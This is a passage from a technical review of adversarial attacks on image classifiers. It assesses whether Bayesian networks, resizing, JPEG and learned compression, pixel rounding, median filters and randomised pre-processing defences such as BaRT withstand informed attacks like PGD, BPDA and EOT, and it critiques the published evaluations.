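They tried this on a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST digits. Such a network should be confident about digits and uncertain about letters, so a user could filter out the letters by keeping only low-uncertainty images. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack could make the network uncertain about digits, or lower its uncertainty about letters enough to nearly erase the difference in uncertainty between the two groups. Lowering uncertainty was harder than raising it, but accuracy on the images that passed the filter still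 dropped sharply.

The earlier detector studies did not consider attacks that raise uncertainty. If a system rejects uncertain images, an attacker can use this method to make it reject legitimate ones.

The evidence about dropout is indirect. The network had no convolutions and only two hidden layers of ten units each, and it learned its distribution over weights by variational inference, which is a different approximate Bayesian method from dropout. Still, the attack relies on sampling the model's predictions, which Monte Carlo dropout also allows, so there is little reason to expect dropout to resist it.

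In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua note early hopes that Bayesian models would be inherently robust to attack, but cite several successful attacks on such models. They propose modelling the attacker's behaviour as random and training against many possible attacks. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case of this method with one fixed attack and one fixed set of weights.

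### What the randomness still costs an attacker

For an attacker who has the weights, the extra computation can be small. Dhillon and colleagues needed about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors to compute one gradient for 512 images through their pruned network, and estimated that a thousand such gradients would take six hours. An attacker who uses the unpruned network avoids most of this computation, because they need only one gradient per step.

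An attacker who can only send queries cannot switch the dropout off, and so has to repeat queries to allow for its randomness. Suppose an altered image gets the wrong label on 60% of runs. To be about 95% sure that the wrong label is the more common one, the attacker has to submit the same image about 65 times. Square Attack's 5,000 queries per image could then become 325,000 if every comparison were this close. Most would not be this close, but a service that charges for queries or limits their number could still make such attacks impractical. Adversarial examples made using another model would avoid this problem, since building them requires no queries to the target network.

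Randomness can also help an attacker who needs only one mistake. If an altered image fools a fifth of the sub-networks, submitting it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one wrong answer. The defender can steady the output by averaging many runs, but this removes the noise that hinders query attacks and multiplies the computation for every user. Monte Carlo dropout has the same drawback because it needs 30 to 50 runs per image.

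Monte Carlo dropout can still help detect attacks by people who don't know it is in use, as the detection rates of 75% and 95% show. Those rates come from an attack that stops close to the decision boundary, where the sub-networks' predictions differ most. An operator relying on the detector should also test it with attacks that are not designed to evade it but continue well past the boundary, because on CIFAR-10 the network's predictions were usually less uncertain after those attacks than on the original image.

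## Do resizing, compression and smoothing remove adversarial perturbations?

Blurring, resizing, rounding and JPEG compression usually involve no randomness, so the same image always gives the same result. An attacker who knows which operation is in use can run it on a candidate image and check whether the perturbation survives. The operation protects the network only if no harmful perturbation within the allowed size survives it.

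### Averaging and blurring

Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by replacing each 2×2 block of pixels with its average. This operation, T, is linear, so T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ) for an image x and a perturbation δ. How much of the perturbation survives therefore depends on its pattern, whatever the image.

| Change to the four pixels in a block | Change to their average |
|---|---|
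| +ε, −ε, −ε, +ε (a checkerboard) | 0 |
| +ε or −ε at random | ε/2 (root mean square) |
| +ε, +ε, +ε, +ε | ε |

Resizing removes the checkerboard but leaves the constant change intact. An attacker who knows about the resizing can design a perturbation for the small image and copy each value onto all four pixels of the matching block. Copying doesn't increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, so under an ℓ∞ budget the whole system is exactly as easy to fool as the network alone is on small images. The attack is harder under an ℓ2 budget, because changing four pixels by e takes a perturbation of length 2e.

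The ImageNet pipeline described earlier already merges about 137 pixels of a large photograph into one, and the networks behind it are still easy to fool. (Some resizing software skips most of the old pixels instead of averaging them, which makes a different kind of attack possible.)

Blurring also averages neighbouring pixels but keeps the image the same size. For example, a one-dimensional blur might give each pixel half the weight and each of its two neighbours a quarter. This blur removes a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε, halves one that alternates in pairs (+ε, +ε, −ε, −ε), and leaves a constant one unchanged. Engineers call it a low-pass filter because it lets through low frequencies (gradual changes across the image) and weakens high frequencies (rapid changes).

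Blurring removes fine adversarial patterns but leaves coarse ones. It is also differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through it. Athalye and colleagues note that differentiating through a smooth operation is often enough to defeat it.

### Why a small shift can undo an attack

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) reported some of the most optimistic early results in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*. They printed and scanned an image, measured how it changed, and simulated those changes on adversarial MNIST digits. For each FGSM example, the attacker had raised ε only until the network made a mistake, so accuracy was 0% before the simulated changes.

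| Operation | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% |
| Shift right by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% |
| Added noise | 98.95% | 28.41% |
| Slight blur | 98.70% | 58.60% |
| Crop to 27×27, resize to 28×28 | 98.35% | 78.28% |
| All four in turn | 97.66% | 79.68% |
| Average over five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% |
| Conversion to pure black and white | 98.76% | 99.24% |

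Shifting the image one pixel to the right removes almost none of the perturbation, since only the last column of pixels is lost. Yet it restored the correct label on 65% of the examples. Recovering a label therefore doesn't show that an operation has removed the perturbation. These examples were just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance could push them back.

Retraining had a similar effect. After Graese and colleagues trained the network further on mixed clean and altered digits, it classified 57% of the old examples correctly without any operation applied to them. They also applied the four changes together to 15,000 FGSM examples for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, which then labelled 63% of them correctly.

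They concluded that for reading text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an attacker could keep perturbing the image past the decision boundary. They concede that their argument fails when the attacker submits a digital file, for example to get past an image filter, because the file is never printed or photographed.

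They also considered a car that photographs a road sign 30 times in a second. If each frame has a 10% chance of being misread, they put the chance of 15 errors at about one in a million. That calculation treats the frames as independent, but all of them show the same altered sign.

### Rounding pixel values

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, use

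g(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · x) / (2ⁱ − 1)

for a pixel x between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits. At 3 bits there are eight levels, 1/7 or about 0.143 apart. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, and that pixel values are spread evenly between the levels.

A pixel changes level only if it was within 0.031 of the next rounding threshold, which is true of about 22% of pixels (0.031/0.143). Rounding erases the change to the other 78%, but it enlarges the change to these 22% from 0.031 to a full level, 0.143. The average shift therefore stays at 0.031 (0.22 × 0.143), while the root-mean-square change more than doubles, to 0.067.

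The attacker can use an ℓ2 budget more effectively by changing only the pixels that would cross a rounding threshold. Increasing a pixel that is 0.001 below a threshold by about 0.001 changes its rounded value by 0.143, so rounding can amplify a well-targeted perturbation.

MNIST is a special case because almost all its pixels are close to black or white. If images are rounded to 1 bit with a threshold of 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can flip only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, which are mostly at the edges of pen strokes. This real restriction on the attacker explains Graese and colleagues' result of 99%. It doesn't carry over to photographs, which have few pixels at the extremes and lose much of their content at 1 bit per channel.

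Even for digits, Xu and colleagues advise against relying on rounding alone. They describe an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. People see plain grey, but after rounding to 1 bit the image can show any pattern the attacker chooses.

### Median filters and feature squeezing

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which in a 3×3 window is the fifth of the nine sorted values. If an attacker turns one pixel in a smooth grey area white, the white value sorts last, so the filter never picks it. But if the attacker raises all nine pixels by ε, the median also rises by ε. Unlike rounding, a median filter can never increase the largest change to any pixel.

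Xu and colleagues tested rounding, median filtering and non-local means, which averages similar-looking patches from a wider area. They built 100 adversarial examples per attack without taking these operations into account. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network. The last column is for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that makes large changes to as few pixels as possible.

| Operation | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner, few pixels |
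|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.11% | 21% | 29% | 84% | 7% |
| 2×2 median filter | 89.29% | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% |

The median filter works well against the attack that changes only a few pixels, as expected from its mechanism, while rounding hardly helps. More surprisingly, FGSM, the crudest attack here, is the hardest to undo. Xu and colleagues suspect the reason is its larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.86 for FGSM and 0.29 for the stronger Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack.

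Xu and colleagues mainly proposed using these operations to detect adversarial examples. Their detector classifies the image before and after each operation and sums the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. The total ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete disagreement. If the largest total over all the operations exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. The best combinations of operations caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting between 4% and 8% of clean images. The detection rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was only 21%.

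Warren He and colleagues built an adaptive attack by adding the detector's score to the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They reported 100% success against an early version of the detector. Xu and colleagues ran the attack on their final MNIST detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label counted as success.

Many of the resulting images were unrecognisable, because the attack had no limit on perturbation size. When Xu and colleagues trimmed the perturbations to at most 0.3 per pixel, the attack's success rate fell to 1%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they trimmed the perturbations after the search had finished, and a search that kept to that limit from the start might have found others that worked. They also ran this test only on MNIST, where rounding works best.

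### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds numbers, but the numbers it rounds describe patterns rather than single pixels. The encoder splits the image into a brightness channel and two colour channels and cuts each into 8×8 blocks. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, which the encoder divides by a step size and rounds to a whole number. The steps are larger for finer patterns, which people notice less, and a lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

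In JPEG's standard brightness table at quality 75, the rounding step is 8 for the uniform tone and about 50 for the finest pattern. If an attacker raises every pixel in a block by 1 on the 8-bit scale, the coefficient for the uniform tone rises by 8, exactly one step, so the change survives compression intact. If the attacker instead adds a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the finest coefficient changes by about 6.6. In a smooth block that coefficient starts near zero, and 6.6 is far less than half a step, so it rounds back to zero. A checkerboard of +5 and −5 changes it by about 33, which rounds up to 50, so JPEG strengthens that part of the perturbation.

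Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found a similar dependence on perturbation size. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network, with FGSM at ε = 1, 5 and 10 on the 8-bit scale and compressed the attacked images at quality 75. On clean images, the network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. The attack at ε = 1 reduced that label's average probability to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. At ε = 5 and 10, compression made almost no difference.

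They hypothesized that nearly all training photographs have been JPEG-compressed, and that adversarial perturbations push an image out of the set of pictures that JPEG can produce. Compressing the image again would then bring it back. To test whether any noise of the same strength would work, they took the change that compression had made to each adversarial image, shuffled its values among the pixels and added the result to the adversarial image instead. This made the average probability of the original label even lower than it was for the adversarial image. The effect of JPEG therefore depended on the structure of the change, although they could not say why it worked.

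*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) was more hopeful, reporting that JPEG compression, especially in ensembles, could dramatically reduce the effects of attacks. However, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a trade-off in which strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while mild compression often leaves the perturbation in place. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which JPEG at quality 10, which visibly damages a picture, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples at ε = 16.

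All these attacks ignored the compression. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that matters, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 8/255. With JPEG applied to its inputs, the network was 70.3% accurate on clean images and 60.8% accurate on PGD examples built without knowledge of JPEG. When the attacker computed gradients through a smooth approximation of JPEG, accuracy fell to 5.2% after ten steps and 0.02% after 400. BPDA, using a small network trained to imitate JPEG as the stand-in, reduced accuracy to 0.24%.

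Even the 60.8% accuracy depends on the network. When Räber and colleagues repeated the unaware attack on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, accuracy after JPEG compression was only 15.3%.

Applying JPEG compression many times does not make it a much better defence, though it can appear to because the extra rounds mask the gradients. With 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9% under an attack that computed gradients through all 50, but only 7.1% under an attack that computed them through a single round. Some of the same researchers had earlier argued that repeated compression strengthened the defence, and this test showed that they were wrong.

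### Rebuilding the image from clean parts

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) suspected that rounding and JPEG were too simple and looked for operations that remove more of the adversarial perturbation. They tested cropping and rescaling, rounding to 3 bits, JPEG at quality 75, and two more elaborate methods.

Total variation minimisation drops a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the image from the rest. The rebuilt image stays close to the remaining values but has a low total variation, roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Small speckles raise that sum, so the method smooths them away.

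Quilting keeps none of the original pixels. It replaces every 5×5 patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs, and joins the patches where the seams show least.

Both methods also damage clean images, so Guo and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on transformed images. With quilting, the retrained network resisted 80% to 90% of adversarial examples built against an ordinary ResNet-50. The protection was weaker when the attacker had the retrained network but did not account for the transformation. When the perturbation's norm was 6% of the image's, networks with cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting classified between 31% and 50% of images correctly, depending on the attack. Networks with rounding or JPEG compression classified fewer correctly.

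They expected the two elaborate methods to also resist an informed attacker, because both are random and hard to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues tested this a few months later. They used BPDA against rounding and JPEG, EOT against cropping, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting.

The smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues considered was 1% of the image's length, and their strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy against it. At that size, the new attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label on every image.

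The quilting result is the most instructive because the attack succeeded even though the network received no pixels that the attacker had changed. The attack worked by influencing which clean patches the program picked.

### Learned compression

More recent work replaces JPEG with neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training usually minimises the sum of the code's length and the distortion, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt images. Some systems are also trained for realism, so that the rebuilt images as a group look like natural photographs. If the code doesn't preserve the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a decoder trained this way fills in a plausible one.

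Räber and colleagues tested several such systems as pre-processing for ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images, and CRDR has adjustable realism.

| Compression | Clean | PGD, unaware | PGD, white-box | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
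| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 57.6% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

The unaware attack did far better than the white-box attack, which alone would have made Hyperprior look almost perfect. This difference is a warning sign of gradient masking. Räber and colleagues confirmed the masking by replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, which left the white-box attack about as unsuccessful as before.

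No single attack worked best against every system. BPDA with the identity function performed poorly against the realistic systems, perhaps partly because it ran for only 10 steps, while BPDA with a trained imitation ran for 100.

High realism seems to help CRDR. Räber and colleagues ran white-box PGD on 5,000 images to test how much of the advantage remains under a longer attack.

| PGD steps | Low realism, ε = 4/255 | High realism, ε = 4/255 | Low realism, ε = 8/255 | High realism, ε = 8/255 |
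|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 disappears. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism falls by less than one percentage point between 200 and 400 steps, so this attack may not be able to lower it much below about 19%. Accuracy with JPEG is 0.26% in the same test.

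Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself, not masking, makes these systems harder to attack. Their evidence is reasonable but incomplete. The loss surface was equally rough at both realism settings, which suggests that realism doesn't add masking, but it was about six times rougher than for the bare classifier. Attacks on repeated CRDR also worked better when they computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used. This result and the extra roughness relative to the bare classifier both suggest that some masking remains and that a better attack could lower the 19%.

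Realistic CRDR lowers the same ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by nearly 19 points, from about 81% without compression.

### Operations on networks for small devices

Pre-processing is popular on phones and cameras because it takes little computation and needs no retraining. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether results from large networks hold for the networks these devices run. They compared ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which save computation by filtering each channel separately and then mixing the channels. They ran FGSM, without knowledge of the pre-processing, on 500 images that all three networks classified correctly. The table shows the share of fooled images for which each operation restored the correct label at the smallest perturbation budget.

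| Operation | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| 5×5 median filter | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Halve and re-enlarge | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

Mukta and colleagues attribute the gap to the channel-by-channel design, which they suggest concentrates the perturbation in a direction that smoothing cannot reverse. They did not test this mechanism directly. They compared three networks under one attack, so many other differences between the networks could explain the gap.

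The reported results also suggest a problem with the pixel scale. The smallest budget was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about an eighth of one 8-bit level. Yet the image quality reported for ResNet50 implies a mean squared error of about 0.5 on the 8-bit scale, some 30 times what that budget allows. Dropping the fractions when converting images to whole numbers would explain this, because it would lower about half the values by a full level.

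For EfficientNetB0, the measured difference between clean and attacked images was very large and identical at every budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude those quality figures from their comparison. The recovery rates were near zero and also the same at every budget, so a scaling error may have affected them too.

Pre-processing lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy by up to 45 points but almost never corrected an adversarial image. The researchers therefore propose using it to detect adversarial images, by rejecting any image whose prediction changes a lot after pre-processing, as Xu and colleagues do. But if clean predictions change and adversarial ones do not, that rule would reject the clean images. The researchers did not measure detection or false alarm rates, so the proposal is untested.

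The ResNet50 figures are more plausible and are consistent with the older work. Simple operations undo some small FGSM perturbations, and how good an image looks after pre-processing does not predict which operation will remove them best.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

The case for smoothing and compression rests largely on the idea that perturbations are mainly fine, high-frequency detail. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000 restored more accuracy than JPEG, especially at high compression. The paper attributes the gains mainly to removing high frequencies.

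That result could arise even if perturbations were not concentrated in high frequencies. If the signs in an FGSM perturbation were random, its energy would be spread evenly over all frequencies, and averaging 2×2 blocks would remove three quarters of it. Photographs would lose much less because most of their energy is in the low frequencies. A filter can therefore help against an attack designed without knowledge of it simply because the picture is smoother than the perturbation.

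Heavy smoothing is a stricter test, because an informed attacker should fail against it if adversarial perturbations have to be high-frequency. The ImageNet pipeline removes nearly all the fine detail of a large photograph, but the block-copying argument shows that an attacker can reproduce any perturbation of the small image in the large one. The white-box results on JPEG also suggest that perturbations need not be high-frequency, but they are weaker evidence because JPEG keeps some high frequencies and its rounding can enlarge a perturbation.

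Räber and colleagues also found that perturbations against CRDR follow the edges of objects instead of covering the image evenly. At high realism, they can also change the texture that the decoder adds. Attacks seem to use whatever kinds of detail the pre-processing lets through, so ordinary FGSM examples may contain high frequencies only because nothing filtered them out.

### In front of an adversarially trained network

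Pre-processing does not change the network's weights, so it can be combined with adversarial training, and the benefits may add up. Xu and colleagues found some support for this on MNIST. They attacked digits with PGD at ε = 0.4, above the 0.3 used in training. Adversarial training alone gave 14.8% accuracy, rounding pixels to 1 bit alone gave 87.6%, and the two together gave 94.2%. However, the attack did not take the rounding into account, and rounding is unusually effective on MNIST because its pixels are nearly black and white.

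Results on colour images under informed attacks are worse. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did not make it more robust. As described earlier, combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding or ME-Net produced less robust networks than adversarial training alone did.

Räber and colleagues ran the broadest test, placing realistic CRDR in front of eleven of the best ImageNet models on RobustBench. CRDR lowered every model's accuracy, on clean images and at every budget. The averages over the models are as follows.

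| Images | Without CRDR | With CRDR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 76.0% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 42.9% | 36.3% |

The true losses under attack are probably larger, because CRDR also makes the gradients less useful and a longer attack would find more errors. Räber and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Compression may discard features that these networks have learned to rely on, or the networks may be so specialised in clean and PGD-altered images that they handle compressed ones poorly. Retraining the networks on compressed adversarial images would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should fix the second problem but could not restore the information that compression discards.

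## Does random pre-processing do better than fixed pre-processing?

If a program always blurs or compresses images in the same way, an attacker can test a perturbation in advance. If it picks the operation at random for each prediction, the attacker needs a perturbation that survives most of the possible choices. This has helped against attackers with no access to the system, but most random defences have failed about as badly as fixed ones against attackers who know how the choices are made. The clearest exception is randomised smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

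### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet network.

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the 299×299 image to r×r.
2. Place the result at a random position in a 331×331 frame and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.

An image r pixels wide has 332 − r possible positions along each side of the frame, so the number of patterns is

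Σ (332 − r)² = 33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

The networks needed no retraining. On 5,000 images that they had all classified correctly, accuracy with the random steps was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of attacker. The first did not know about the random steps. The second attacked one fixed pattern, with the image unresized in the centre of the frame. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, using five image sizes with up to five positions each. The table shows how often Inception v3 still labelled images correctly with the random steps in place. DeepFool is an iterative attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

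| Attack | Unaware | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The two iterative attacks did worse than FGSM because they stop just past the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can restore the correct label. In a further test, Xie and colleagues built Carlini-Wagner examples for images 330 pixels wide, and Inception v3 classified 2.6% of them correctly. Enlarging the images by one pixel raised accuracy to 97.8%, so much of the apparent protection did not depend on having 12,528 patterns.

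EOT needs only a random sample of the patterns at each step, so an attacker doesn't have to attack them all at once, which Xie and colleagues thought computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, with a budget of 0.031 instead of the 0.039 (10/255) used for the 32.8% figure. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. They thought the attack on 21 patterns had overfitted to those patterns.

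### The 2017 defence competition

Random resizing did much better in a competition that Google Brain ran for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 new images, then ran every defence on the images the attacks produced. The perturbation budget varied from 4/255 to 16/255, and the attacks could not query the defences.

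Xie's team put random resizing and padding in front of a network trained on adversarial examples from several models, and averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns. This entry scored 0.924 and came second of 107. The same network without the random steps scored 0.773 and came 56th. A neural network trained to remove adversarial perturbations came first with 0.953.

These scores average over all the attacks, including weak ones. Against the attack that damaged each network most, the runner-up classified only 25.2% of images correctly, the winner 11.8%, and the network without random steps 1.9%. However, the weights of the network without random steps were public, and the winning attack team had built its examples partly on that network, so it faced something close to a white-box attack. The competition is good evidence that random resizing hinders transferred examples, but it did not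 test an attacker who could target the defence itself.

### Dropping pixels at random

Dropout can also be applied to the image. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, multiply each colour value by a random mask:

X′ = M ∘ X, where each entry of M is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise

The masks are applied during both training and prediction. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can recognise an image with most of its values missing. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained and tested with 90% of the values removed had 81.1% accuracy, compared with 93.9% on complete images. Training with a different drop rate for each image, from 0 to 100%, raised accuracy at 90% removal to 83.0%.

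Higher drop rates made the networks more robust under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets and against attacks that change only 3% of the pixels. The attack was adaptive, as it averaged the gradients from ten masks at each step, but ten is very few at a 90% drop rate. Any given colour value is dropped by all ten masks 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and then receives no gradient at that step. The other values receive one or two gradients each on average. ME-Net also removes random pixels, and the stronger attack on it averaged 40 draws per step.

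An attacker could also compute gradients on the complete image. The network trained with varying drop rates has learned to recognise nearly complete images too, so those gradients might be useful and would contain no noise from the masks. The same approach worked against stochastic activation pruning, where the attacker switched the pruning off.

Some of the robustness may still be real. In the network trained with missing pixels, the first layer's filters concentrated their weight on the central pixel. Hosseini and colleagues point out that adversarially trained MNIST networks develop similar filters.

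### A barrage of random transformations

If attackers can average over 12,528 patterns, a defender might try using far more. Edward Raff and colleagues did this in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which picks several operations at random and applies them in random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the operations include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising.

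*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that choosing k operations out of n in a random order gives n!/(n − k)! sequences. Choosing five out of ten would give 30,240, before counting the random settings. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT's robust accuracy was 24 times as high as that of earlier defences, and they took care to test it with a combination of EOT and BPDA.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that BPDA was the weak point. They rebuilt BaRT, whose code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it using 40-step PGD with EOT at ε = 16/255 and varied only the source of the gradients.

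| Gradients through the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable operations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| BPDA, mostly with trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| BPDA, identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained imitations were small convolutional networks in which each output pixel depended only on input pixels at most 11 away, so they could not imitate a crop, which can move pixels much further in a 224-pixel image. They were also trained on untransformed images, whereas most operations in a BaRT sequence receive an image that earlier operations have already changed. One bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

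Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind, using 33 differentiable transformations and an automatic search for the most robust settings. They attacked this defence at ε = 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Their new attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

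AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it, and the network may well classify the same image correctly on the next random draw of the pre-processing.

The new attack differs from ordinary EOT in three ways. It averages the logits over the draws and maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the right-class logit, which gives less noisy gradients than averaging the cross-entropy loss. It halves the gradients that pass through the ResNet's main layers, giving more weight to the shortcuts around them, which helps a perturbation found on one draw work on others. It also uses momentum, so each step takes many earlier gradients into account. On Imagenette, momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%.

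With adversarial training and no random transformations, networks kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy to only 8.7% and 41.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to weak training examples, because their attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength and they could run only 50 for each training example.

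### Most random defences are not random enough

Only an elaborate attack broke that defence, but much simpler attacks break older random defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated five published attacks that had used EOT or similar averaging, but with only one draw per step and usually with more steps or smaller ones. The table compares the attacks by the number of gradients computed per image and by success rate.

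| Defence | Gradients, with averaging | Success | Gradients, one draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on added noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

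PGD works without EOT here because the errors from individual draws largely cancel over many small steps. An ordinary 200-step PGD attack would have broken random resizing, so the original evaluation missed the weakness mainly because it relied on FGSM and on attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

Only the first two defences in the table are random pre-processing, and k-winners-take-all is not random. The result for activation pruning is doubtful because Gao and colleagues reused Athalye and colleagues' flawed implementation of it. However, further tests support the general point. Gao and colleagues rotated ImageNet images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction and attacked them at ε = 8/255. With 50 gradients per image, PGD succeeded every time, whether it took 50 steps with one random draw per step or ten steps with five draws per step.

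EOT starts to help the attacker when the pre-processing is more random. Gao and colleagues tested a defense that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (on the 0 to 1 pixel scale) to ImageNet images, using an attack that aimed for a chosen wrong label. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged gradients over ten noise draws per step and 34.8% when it used one draw.

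### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

More randomness creates another problem. A network that has never seen heavily transformed images classifies them badly, so the defender has to train it on them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. Let F be the classifier and t_θ the transformation with random draw θ. The classifier is invariant to the transformation if

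F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every draw θ and every image x

If this holds exactly, the transformation never changes an answer, so any perturbation that fools the bare network also fools the defended one.

The argument uses a single number x instead of an image. Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The best classifier is sign(x), which returns +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The attacker can move x by up to 1. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

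The figures in the third and fourth columns below are from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. The last column is their product, which is robust accuracy in the usual sense.

| Stage | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | sign(x) | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | sign(x + θ) | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
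| Retrained on the new inputs | sign(x + θ − 1) | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
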